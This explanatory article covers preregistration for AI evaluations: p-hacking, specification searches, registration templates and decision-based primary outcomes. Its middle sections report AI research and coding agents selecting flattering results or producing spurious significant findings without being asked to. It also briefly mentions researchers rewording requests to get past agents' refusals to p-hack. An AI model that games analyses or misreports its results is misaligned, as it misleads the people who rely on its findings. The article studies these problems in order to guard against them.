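# Preregistration in AI evaluation: fixing predictions, the main number and the sample size before collecting data

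## What is preregistration, and who asks AI evaluators for it?

Preregistration means recording a study's predictions, measures and planned analysis before the data exist, or at least before anyone on the team has seen them. The record is dated and nobody can change it afterwards, so readers can check whether the reported result is the one the team set out to test. Medical researchers adopted the practice first, and psychologists followed in the 2010s. Some researchers now recommend it for AI evaluation, which tests what AI models can do and how they behave.

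Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace the language model behind its customer help line with a newer one. Its evaluation team sends each model 200 test prompts, drawn separately at random from the same pool, and scores the answers on five measures: correctness, tone, length, refusals of harmless requests, and unsafe advice. The models score about the same on the first four, but the older model gives unsafe advice in reply to 40 prompts (20%) and the newer one in reply to 25 (12.5%). The team then writes a report that describes the study as a test of whether the newer model is safer and leaves out the other four comparisons. Every figure in the report is correct, but readers will assume the team set out to compare only safety, when it in fact compared the models on five measures and reported the one with a favorable result.

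In 1998 the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named this habit HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". Even honest researchers can do it, because once they have seen that safety improved, they can easily believe they expected it all along.

Preregistration separates confirmatory analysis from exploratory analysis, which such a report mixes. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers test a stated prediction with a method they fixed in advance. In an exploratory analysis, they choose what to compare after looking at the data, so their findings can suggest a hypothesis but not test it. The help-line team's safety finding is exploratory. To test it, the team would have to write down its prediction that the newer model will give unsafe advice less often, along with how it will identify unsafe advice, how many prompts it will use and which statistical test it will apply. It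 would then deposit that record somewhere with a date and run both models on fresh prompts. The team could still look at the other four measures, provided the report labels them as exploratory. The record also prevents a less visible problem, in which researchers see the data and then choose among the many defensible settings, exclusions and scoring rules that can each change a result.

The AI developer Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it and where to focus safety research next, according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

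### The statistics, in one example

The help-line figures illustrate two statistical terms that preregistrations use. The effect size is how large the difference is, here 7.5 percentage points. A different set of 200 prompts per model would have produced a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval with a method that, over many repeated studies, gives a range containing the true difference 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 0.3 to 14.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial improvement to one that removes most of the unsafe answers.

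The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally safe. Here it is about 0.04, which is below the 0.05 threshold that many fields use for statistical significance. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the models are equally safe, but the calculation starts by assuming that they are.

When two models do not really differ, a test at the 0.05 threshold still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, called a false positive. With five unrelated measures, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, though it is lower if the measures tend to move together. The chance of at least one that favors the newer model is about 12%. The team's p-value of 0.04 can therefore be read as the result of a single test only if the team had planned to judge the models on unsafe advice,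 and a reader cannot tell that from the finished report alone.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. If the true rates of unsafe advice are 20% and 12.5%, a study with 200 prompts per model will detect the difference only about 53% of the time. Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the effect. With samples this small, a difference must reach roughly 7 points to be significant, so if the newer model were really better by 3 points, any significant result in its favour would overstate the gain more than twofold. Preregistration alone does not solve these problems, so a useful record also fixes the sample size.

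### From drug trials to machine learning

The original concern in medicine was unpublished trials. A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the favourable ones, and doctors had no list of trials that would show them which were missing. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that, from July 2005, its members would consider a new trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. In 2007 the US Congress made registration a legal duty for many trials of drugs and devices.

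Psychologists turned to preregistration because of failed replications. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, reported its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. Statistically significant results had appeared in 97% of the original studies but appeared in only 36% of the replications, and the effects were on average about half as large. Some of the findings that failed to replicate may still be true. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some replications had departed from the original procedures or used quite different populations, and that a single replication can miss a real effect by chance. Still, a drop that large is what one would expect if researchers had been selecting significant results from underpowered studies, and it persuaded many psychologists that they needed a way to show what they had planned.

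Two public services made preregistration easy. The non-profit Center for Open Science runs the Open Science Framework (OSF), which stores a frozen, time-stamped copy of a study plan. AsPredicted, launched by three behavioural scientists in 2015, reduces the plan to a short questionnaire. Both services let researchers keep a registration private at first, and AsPredicted lets them keep it private indefinitely. Readers can't check a study against a private registration until someone releases it.

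A registered report is a preregistration that a journal reviews before the data are collected. Authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan, reviewers assess the plan, and the editors commit to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013. Ordinary preregistration doesn't require anyone to review the plan, and a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull. Since publication of a registered report doesn't depend on the result, authors have much less reason to hunt for a significant one.

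Machine-learning researchers tried the same idea a few years later. A workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 invited papers that consisted of a hypothesis and an experimental plan, with the experiments to be run after reviewers accepted the proposal. In 2021 Emiel van Miltenburg, Chris van der Lee and Emiel Krahmer published *Preregistering NLP Research*, which argued for preregistration in language technology and listed registration questions for different types of study. The test questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) usually exist, often in public, long before a study begins, so "before the data" has to mean before the team has run the models in question on those tasks. An outsider will find that much harder to verify than the date on which a hospital enrolled its first patient in a drug trial.

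### Who asks AI evaluators to preregister

The institutions and authors below advise AI evaluators to preregister, but none of them requires it. Most of this advice dates from 2025 and 2026, and some of it is much firmer than the rest.

The clearest official endorsement of preregistration is in *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not build. In the glossary, the Network writes that preregistration of AI evaluations is "considered best practice". It defines this as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before the evaluators begin setting up the model they will test. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union. It completed the guidance, its first of this kind, around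 the time of a Seoul meeting described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by its UK member, the AI Security Institute.

That definition requires a team to draft its report of results in advance, and so to decide which figures it will show and in what order. But the Network does not ask for a public deposit, a date that an outsider could check, or a prediction, so an internal sign-off would satisfy the definition. The word "preregistration" does not appear in the steps that form the body of the guidance, so an evaluator could complete them all without registering anything.

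Some of those steps serve part of the same purpose. The Network tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring in advance, to use a power analysis where possible when choosing the number of test items, and to record the settings they tried and discarded. It also recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. The split guards against tuning a prompt to the same questions that produce the published score. It would not have stopped the help-line team from scoring an untouched final set on five measures and reporting only one. It also leaves only 40 to 60 items of a 200-item benchmark for the reported result, although the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers usually matter more.

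The most detailed procedure comes from academic and policy researchers. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. At the end of the third, after settling its goals, method and analysis but before collecting any data, the team registers its plan in a time-stamped repository. The plan includes success criteria, stated in terms of metrics and the uncertainty of the estimates, and a justification of how the team will analyse the results. In the final phase, the team completes the registration with a report that explains every deviation from the plan. The procedure is meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established evaluation process, and its worked examples range from attempts to provoke false statements from GPT-3 to a choice between two face-recognition systems.

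The protocol's weak point is the period between registration and the final report. Carro and colleagues schedule pilot tests after registration and allow the team to change the protocol if the pilots reveal problems. Once the full data are in, they have the team explore them for unexpected patterns and "adjust the analysis plan" before running the planned analysis. Any analysis the team adjusts at that point is exploratory, however good the reasons. The protocol relies on disclosure, which works if the team reports the change and presents the original analysis beside the new one. A stricter version would put the pilots before registration and run the registered analysis before anyone explored the data. PREP-Eval has no official standing, and the Network does not list it among the 27 works in its bibliography.

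On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft for comment, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft covers defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. It lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as aims and does not mention preregistration. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the recommendations include publishing confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims. Such reporting would have shown readers of the help-line study how wide the range of plausible differences was, but it would not have revealed the four missing comparisons. Comments closed on 31 March,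 and the Network was still citing the initial draft in its July guidance.

European rules come closest to requiring preregistration, though the requirement is broader. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Network points out, developers have to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the result should reflect what the evaluators meant to test and not a flaw in the set-up, that it should hold in conditions outside the test, and that others should be able to obtain it again. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A dated plan would be good evidence that a developer had not selected its result, but a signatory could try to meet the three requirements by other means. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research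 institute RAND, is organised around the same three qualities and covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation. As the title indicates, RAND considers its suggestions preliminary. Its summary, like NIST's announcement, does not mention preregistration.

Medical practice carries over most directly to human uplift studies, which measure whether people perform a task better with an AI system than without it. These are often randomised trials, with recruited participants, a comparison group and a first day of enrolment that a registry can record. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard framework of four kinds of validity and adds a fifth principle on transparency, repeatability and verification, where a clinical researcher would expect to find registration. In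 November 2026, NIST opened a second draft on uplift studies for comment until 22 February 2027, announcing it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that replaced "artificial intelligence" under an executive order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

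## Why can the same AI evaluation give opposite answers?

The help-line team compared two models on five measures but reported only one of the measures. Before it had any scores, it also had to choose model versions, word the prompts and decide what to do when a model refused to answer. Other careful people would have chosen differently. Statisticians call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, and one complete set of them is a specification. A team is p-hacking if it tries specifications until one gives the result it wants, then reports that one. A team can do this unintentionally if it keeps adjusting the set-up until the result looks right.

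*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper, lists 31 such choices for experiments that use language models as participants. Most of them apply to any AI evaluation.

### From the model to the statistical test

The team first picks a model and a version. A product name can cover several versions, and a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

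Prompt wording and layout can also have large effects. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked 20 models to classify each of 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or an AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them as AI when given one review at a time, and 13 when given batches of ten. The number GPT 5.1 Chat labelled as AI rose from 2 to 8 when the prompt included a hint that polished or generic prose might be a sign of AI. Wording does not always have such effects. In a pre-specified comparison in *Sticks and Stones*, positive and negative emotional framings of a prompt gave results 0.04 percentage points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.42.

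Sampling settings, such as temperature, control the randomness in a model's answers. A higher temperature gives more varied answers. Thomas and colleagues had models judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. Grok 4.20 chose the later day in 48% of pairs at temperature 0 and in 58% at temperature 2. With 100 pairs, chance could produce a gap of that size, but a researcher who had tried both settings could still report only the more convenient result.

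The compute budget limits how many words, turns or tool calls a model can use before it must answer. A larger budget can change a model's strategy as well as its average score, so a team changes the comparison if it gives one model a larger budget than another.

How a team handles refusals and retries can change a close result. Suppose that 20 of the newer help-line model's 200 replies were refusals and the older model never refused. If the team counts refusals as safe answers, the rate of unsafe advice is 20% for the older model and 12.5% for the newer one, and the p-value is 0.04, as before. If it drops refusals, the newer model's rate becomes 25 in 180, or 13.9%, and the p-value rises to 0.11. If it resends each refused prompt, some of the new replies may be unsafe, which would change the rate again.

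Parsing means turning a model's text into a score. A strict rule may reject "probably Day 2" while a lenient one accepts it. Under one setting in the food-diary task, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the later day in 62.9% of its valid answers, which implies 39 out of 62. If the other 38 pairs had also produced valid answers, the rate could have been anywhere from 39% to 77%.

Many teams use a second language model to grade the answers, and a grader that works well on one task may work poorly on another. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) had two models grade reasoning about imaginary and historical systems of physics, and found that a grader's reliability in one system did not carry over to another.

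Even the order in which the instructions list metrics can affect which ones get reported. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave an automated research system called Agent Laboratory two equally valid accuracy measures. The system used only the shape-weighted measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, but used both measures in 17 of 20 runs when the colour-weighted measure came first.

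The last two choices are which data to exclude and which statistical test to use. The help-line team might drop very short answers or prompts it now considers ambiguous. Its p-value of 0.04 comes from a standard test of two proportions, but some statistical software adds a small adjustment by default, called a continuity correction. With the correction, the same 40 and 25 unsafe answers give a p-value of 0.058, above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

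With two defensible options for each of these eleven choices, a team has 2¹¹, or 2,048, specifications. With three options each, it has 177,147.

### How often a search finds something that is not there

If the two help-line models did not really differ, the team would have about a 23% chance of at least one false positive when testing five independent measures at the 5% level. With 20 measures, the chance would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

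Real specifications are rarely independent. Two parsing rules applied to the same 200 answers will agree about most of them, so a false positive under one rule will probably appear under the other. If all 20 specifications always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 5%, so a reader can't work out the risk from the number of specifications alone. Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence, since 20 analyses of the same answers may agree only because they share the same sampling error.

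Changing the model or prompt produces new answers, and it may also change which conclusion is correct. A model might really give unsafe advice less often than another model under long instructions and more often under short ones. Two teams could then reach opposite conclusions and both be right about what they tested. They would be wrong only if they claimed their result applied to the models in general.

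### One question, 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. To find out whether language models do the same, Vaccaro ran every combination of:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- three anchor distances (high, medium and low)
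- three ways of presenting the anchor (comparative, embedded and incidental)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep or drop)

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

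A researcher could pick from these results and report that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they anchor in the opposite direction. The researcher could even report consistent human-like anchoring in three models from different families. Readers would take that for a robustness check, although it came from a much larger set of results, most of which showed something else.

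Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. An ordinary researcher would also have fewer choices than the 2,430 specifications suggest, because most would average over the five questions and three anchor distances. That would probably narrow the range of results, but it leaves 162 specifications, which is still more than enough to search for a preferred result. The range also reflects both chance variation and real differences between models.

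### Why cheap reruns make this worse

Psychologists also have many analytic choices, but each new experiment takes money, participants and time. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks cost little to rerun, but their fixed questions and standard metrics leave researchers fewer choices. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents have neither limit, since a researcher has thousands of defensible set-ups and can try another in seconds for pennies. Benchmarks also restrict choices less when the model is tested as an agent, because the evaluator then chooses its tools, memory and budget too.

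AI assistants have also made the analysis much less work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes this change in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on its users. Analysts' time once limited how many comparisons anyone could try, and an AI assistant removes that limit. The team behind the system now audits finished sessions for requests to search across metrics or time windows, add exclusions after the fact, or extend an experiment after seeing its results.

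### Language models as annotators

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, for example to mark which posts are hostile, and then run statistical tests on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts per task. It tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels and compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

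Someone who wanted a false result could nearly always get one by choosing the right model and prompt. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. The 94.4% figure is less surprising than it looks, because each task had at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time.

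Accidental errors are more worrying. A researcher who picked a reasonable combination at random would reach the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Missed effects were more common than false positives. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, so writing prompts more carefully would not have removed the errors. Baumann and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, preregistering the model and prompt and reporting every combination tried.

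The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are now old. In the peer-review task of Thomas and colleagues, none of the five newest models labelled more than 2% of the reviews as AI under any of the 11 set-ups. Trying different set-ups may therefore change newer models' results less on simple labelling tasks, but this evidence comes from one task with 100 items.

### AI researchers that p-hack without being told to

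Luo and colleagues tested two systems that run machine-learning research from start to finish, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test result. Researchers should ignore test scores when choosing what to report, because test data are meant for a single final check. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

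Both systems' designers had given the selection step access to test scores, but nobody had instructed either system to favour flattering ones. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately picked favourable metrics.

Newer agents have similar trouble with ordinary data analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An agent that had fixed one valid test in advance would report a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the agent with the highest rate 98%. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data, so the correction did not solve the problem. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data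 Science* (2026) traces most of the false "yes" answers in its own tests to agents that misread p-values or tried several models and believed the most significant one.

A short statement of belief may be enough to change an agent's conclusions, even without a request for a compelling finding. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents such statements, for example a pro- or anti-immigration view, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged in later rounds, and their choices of which model to report widened the gap. For the effect of immigration on support for welfare, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. A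 gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate. A preregistration that specifies only this quantity may therefore do little to reduce this kind of bias.

Researchers still disagree about how easily agents p-hack under ordinary instructions. Samuel Asher and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex in 2026. Thomas and colleagues cite that work as evidence that AI systems p-hack without human direction, but Miao and colleagues read it as showing that the agents' estimates moved only modestly until someone explicitly pushed them. The A/B-testing team adds that Asher and colleagues got past the agents' refusals to p-hack by rewording the request.

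### What a registration has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a registration template that covers these choices one by one.

| Field | What the team records | What it can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, access date and, for downloadable models, the exact file | Switch models after seeing results |
| Sampling | Temperature, related settings and random seeds | Rerun until the answers look right |
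| Budget | Limits on length, time and retries | Give one condition more room or more attempts |
| Prompts | Full text, with examples and the rules for retrieving documents | Reword until an effect appears |
| Pilot history | Prompts and models tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Hide a search that came before registration |
| Status of each analysis | Confirmatory or exploratory | Present a discovery as a prediction |
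| Outcome and test | Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Change the metric, test or threshold |
| Grading model | Version, grading prompt and handling of disagreements | Swap graders |
| Exclusions | Treatment of refused, malformed or filtered answers | Drop inconvenient answers |
| Robustness checks | Every variant, with a promise to report them all | Show only the variants that worked |
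| Staged decisions | Rules for changing the design after a pilot | Improvise a redesign |
| Sharing | Which outputs, data and code the team will release, and where | Decide afterwards what outsiders may check |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | Register a finished study without lying |

The pilot history matters most when an evaluation is easy to rerun. A team may properly try 15 prompts before settling on one, but if it kept the one that produced the expected effect, the registered test is less severe than it looks. A dishonest team can leave the pilot history blank. Thomas and colleagues avoid that weakness by registering a study for a model that nobody has released yet.

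Their template, which fits the eight questions of the AsPredicted service, is more exact about parsing. The researcher defines a valid answer, states the outcome as a formula over valid answers, and says whether to rerun an invalid answer before excluding it. The researcher also sets the share of invalid answers at which to drop a model. In their own study that limit was 50%, so Gemini's 38 missing answers did not disqualify it.

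### Is registration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar?

In 2023, John Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration is useful in traditional experiments because they are expensive. When a run takes a dollar and 30 seconds, they wrote in a passage Vaccaro quotes, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low price makes it so easy to search for a result without reporting the search. Reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, and researchers who do so now widely accept registration in PROSPERO, a public registry.

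The objection has some force, because a sceptical reader can also rerun a cheap experiment with other settings. But the reader has to guess which settings the authors tried, and few reviewers have the time. Registration is also less of a burden when experiments are cheap. A team can explore freely for a few dollars, register the specification it likes best and test it on fresh items for another dollar.

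Vaccaro argues that sharing code is not enough, because it lets others repeat the reported analysis but leaves out the ones the researchers abandoned. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot four kinds of methodological fault, some of them planted, in AI-generated research. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about as good as guessing. With the code and full logs it reached 74%, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the faultless projects. Those logs recorded every experiment, including the discarded ones, whereas a human team that shares only its final code provides no such record. Reviewers also can't easily tell from a finished analysis whether it was selected from several. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

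Gunsilius and colleagues offer another remedy for work done by AI agents. They rerun the agent on subsamples of the data, measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable, and correct the p-value accordingly. In simulations, this brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. Unlike preregistration, the correction doesn't cover a person rewriting the agent's instructions after seeing results.

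### Is any single specification arbitrary?

Vaccaro concedes that one registered combination of model, prompt and settings can't show that a finding holds for others. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of combinations and the rule for combining their results. The team then has to report the results for every combination, including those that contradict its predictions.

Someone still has to choose which specifications to include. Thomas and colleagues point out that stable results across hand-picked specifications don't limit how large the errors could be in others. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents generate a wide range of plausible analyses, then checking how extreme a reported result is within that range. When they applied this to the human teams' immigration analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%.

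The rule for combining results matters just as much. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises the question of what a reader should conclude from such a spread of results. Without a rule set in advance, the team can decide this after seeing them. Suppose the help-line team registers four prompt styles at three temperatures, and the newer model gives unsafe advice less often in ten of the twelve combinations and more often in the other two. The newer model will probably come out as safer if the rule is to take the average, but it fails if the rule requires it to be at least as safe in every combination.

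## How do you decide which number matters before you have any data?

To choose a useful number, a team has to start from the decision that somebody will make after the study. Registering every setting doesn't make the number useful. The help-line team could fix its prompts, its exclusions and its rule for combining twelve results, and still measure how polite the newer model is when nobody needs to know that.

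Suppose the company has settled on the newer model and is considering a safeguard, a second program that checks each answer before the customer sees it. The team can get from that decision to a number in five steps:

1. Name the decision and the person who takes it. Here, the head of customer service decides whether to pay for the safeguard.
2. List the actions open to that person. Here there are two, launching with the safeguard or without it.
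3. Find the value at which that person would switch from one action to the other. This is the decision threshold.
4. Define the quantity so exactly that two people with the same records would calculate the same figure. Statisticians call a quantity defined in this way an estimand.
5. Register it as the primary outcome, the one measure by which the team agrees to judge the study.

### Finding the threshold

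The safeguard costs 40 units a month, where a unit might be $1,000. Without it, unsafe advice costs the company 1,000 units a month multiplied by the failure rate, the share of conversations in which the model gives unsafe advice. A failure rate of 1% would cost 10 units a month, and a rate of 10% would cost 100. If the safeguard catches every failure, it saves money when the failure rate is above 40/1,000, so the decision threshold is 4%.

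This calculation depends on assumptions that the team should write down. If the safeguard catches only 80% of failures, it saves an average of 800 units per failure, and the threshold rises to 5%. If estimates of the cost of a failure run from 500 to 2,000 units, the threshold could be anywhere from 8% down to 2%. That uncertainty may not affect the decision, because a failure rate of 1% is below the whole range and 12% is above it.

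The threshold also depends on who decides. The company's 1,000 units might cover only refunds and legal claims. If customers suffer another 1,000 units of harm that the company never pays for, a regulator who counted both would want the safeguard at 2%.

Kelly and colleagues similarly advise researchers running randomised trials of AI to set the threshold for practical significance before the analysis, and to weigh an effect against its costs, the scale of use and how critical the task is. They also warn against using generic labels such as "small" and "large" for effects, since the same difference can be trivial in one field and serious in another.

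### Why average accuracy does not settle it

A benchmark usually gives average accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one gives 20 unsafe answers among its 100 mistakes and the other gives 60. If unsafe answers were equally common in customers' conversations, the first model would have a failure rate of 2% and the second 6%. Only the second would need the safeguard, even though both models have 90% accuracy.

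Counting unsafe answers is better, but the team also has to count them under the conditions of deployment. Benchmark questions usually come one at a time, while a customer may ask five in a row. If 1% of answers are unsafe and the errors are independent, 4.9% of five-answer conversations (1 − 0.99⁵) will contain at least one unsafe answer. The rate per conversation is then above the threshold, even though the rate per answer is well below it.

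The mix of questions can instead make the failure rate higher in testing than in deployment. The newer model gave unsafe advice in reply to 12.5% of the team's test prompts, about three times the threshold. But suppose all of those prompts were questions on which a wrong answer could hurt someone, and only one real conversation in five contains such a question. If the model never gives unsafe advice in the other four, its failure rate in deployment is about 2.5%, which is below the threshold, so the safeguard is not worth buying.

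### What a measurement is worth

A simple calculation shows whether a number could change the decision. Suppose that before further testing, the team thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. Launching without the safeguard would cost 20 or 80 units, or 50 on average. The safeguard costs 40, so the head of customer service would buy it.

If a study revealed the true rate, the company could avoid spending the money when the rate was 2%. It would pay 20 units in that case and 40 in the other, for an average of 30. Economists call the average saving of 10 units the value of information. If the company wouldn't have to repeat the decision for a month, it should pay at most that much for the study. A less reliable study, which identified the right rate 90% of the time, would bring the average cost to 33 units, making it worth 7.

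Suppose the team measures average accuracy instead. Accurate models may tend to be safer, so a high score lowers the probability of the 8% failure rate from 50% to 40%. The expected failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 8%, or 4.4%, which is still above the threshold. A low score would strengthen the case for the safeguard. The company buys the safeguard whatever the score, so the measurement is worth nothing for this decision, even though it carries some information about safety.

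Even measuring the failure rate wouldn't help the team decide if they already knew it was either 6% or 10%, because they would use the safeguard in both cases. A team can test any candidate for the primary outcome by asking which result would change the decision. If nobody can name one, the measure belongs in the exploratory analyses.

One objection is that readers of a published evaluation face different costs and decisions. A hospital, for example, might want the safeguard at a failure rate of 0.1%. The team can publish the failure rate with its confidence interval, as well as whether it exceeded 4%, so that other readers can apply their own thresholds.

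### Defining the quantity exactly

"The failure rate" is still too vague to register, because it doesn't specify which conversations count or how to count one that breaks off. Drug regulators address such gaps with the estimand, which *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) defines as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate. The FDA published this guideline in the United States, but it comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards.

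Trial designers build an estimand from several parts, which carry over to AI evaluation fairly directly:

- The population is the set of patients the question is about. For the help line, it is every conversation that customers start in the first three months after launch.
- The conditions are the treatments under comparison. Here they are the newer model with and without the safeguard, running with the same instructions and tools that customers will get.
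- The outcome is what the researchers record for each patient. Here it is whether a conversation contains at least one piece of unsafe advice.
- The summary measure turns those records into one figure. Here it is the percentage of conversations with unsafe advice.

If the safeguard is assumed to catch everything, the team needs to measure only the condition without it.

The designers must also say how they will handle what the guideline calls intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and either change what a measurement means or make it impossible to take. A patient may stop taking the drug, add another or die. In an AI evaluation, the model may refuse, the software may crash or a human participant may give up.

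The guideline describes five strategies for such events. Suppose the team simulates 1,000 conversations, and 80 break off because the model refuses or the software crashes. Unsafe advice appears in 38 of the 920 that finish. When the simulated customers from the other 80 try again, four receive unsafe advice.

| Strategy | How the team counts the 80 broken-off conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
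| Treatment policy | Follow each customer to the end, retries included | 42/1,000 = 4.2% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened had nothing broken off, assuming the same rate as in the rest | 38/920 = 4.1% |
| Composite | Count breaking off as a failure in itself | 118/1,000 = 11.8% |
| While on treatment | Count only what happened before the break | 38/1,000 = 3.8% |
| Principal stratum | Ask only about conversations that would not break off | 38/920 = 4.1% |

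At a threshold of 4%, the company would skip the safeguard under one of these strategies and buy it under the others. Chance alone could move most of these rates by about a percentage point, so a real team would need more data before relying on such small differences. The composite figure also needs a new threshold, because a broken-off conversation probably harms the company less than unsafe advice.

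The treatment-policy figure suits this decision best, because the company bears the consequences of unsafe advice whether it comes on the first try or the second. The team can calculate this figure only if they planned to record the retries, which is one reason the FDA wants trial designers to define the estimand before they design the trial. The team can use different strategies for different intercurrent events, but should keep those events separate from missing data. A refusal by the model is an intercurrent event, because it is part of the behaviour under test. If the team's logging server fails, the conversation still happened, so its lost record counts as missing data.

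The principal-stratum strategy needs particular care when a team compares two models. Each model may refuse different questions, so comparing only the answers each one gave mixes differences between the models with differences between the questions. The same warning appears in the guideline for patients who stop taking their drug. A patient usually gets only one of the treatments, but AI evaluators can put every question to both models and compare them on the questions both answered.

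### Keeping to one primary outcome

Outcome switching means changing a study's primary or secondary outcomes after it has begun. It is most harmful when researchers have already seen the results. A well-known case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The protocol named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight. It did better only on four new measures that the investigators added after a first analysis of the data. Another fifteen new measures showed no benefit. The drug's maker still marketed it for children and teenagers for years.

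In 2015, Jones and colleagues found that the primary outcome had changed between registration and publication in nearly a third of trials. Readers can detect such a change only if the registered outcome is specific. A team that registers "safety" can later choose to count unsafe answers, unsafe conversations or customer complaints without appearing to change anything.

Some decisions depend on several outcomes. If the help-line team made all five of its original measures primary and tested each at the 0.05 level, it would again have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value would then have to fall below 0.01, so the team's result of 0.04 for unsafe advice would not be significant.

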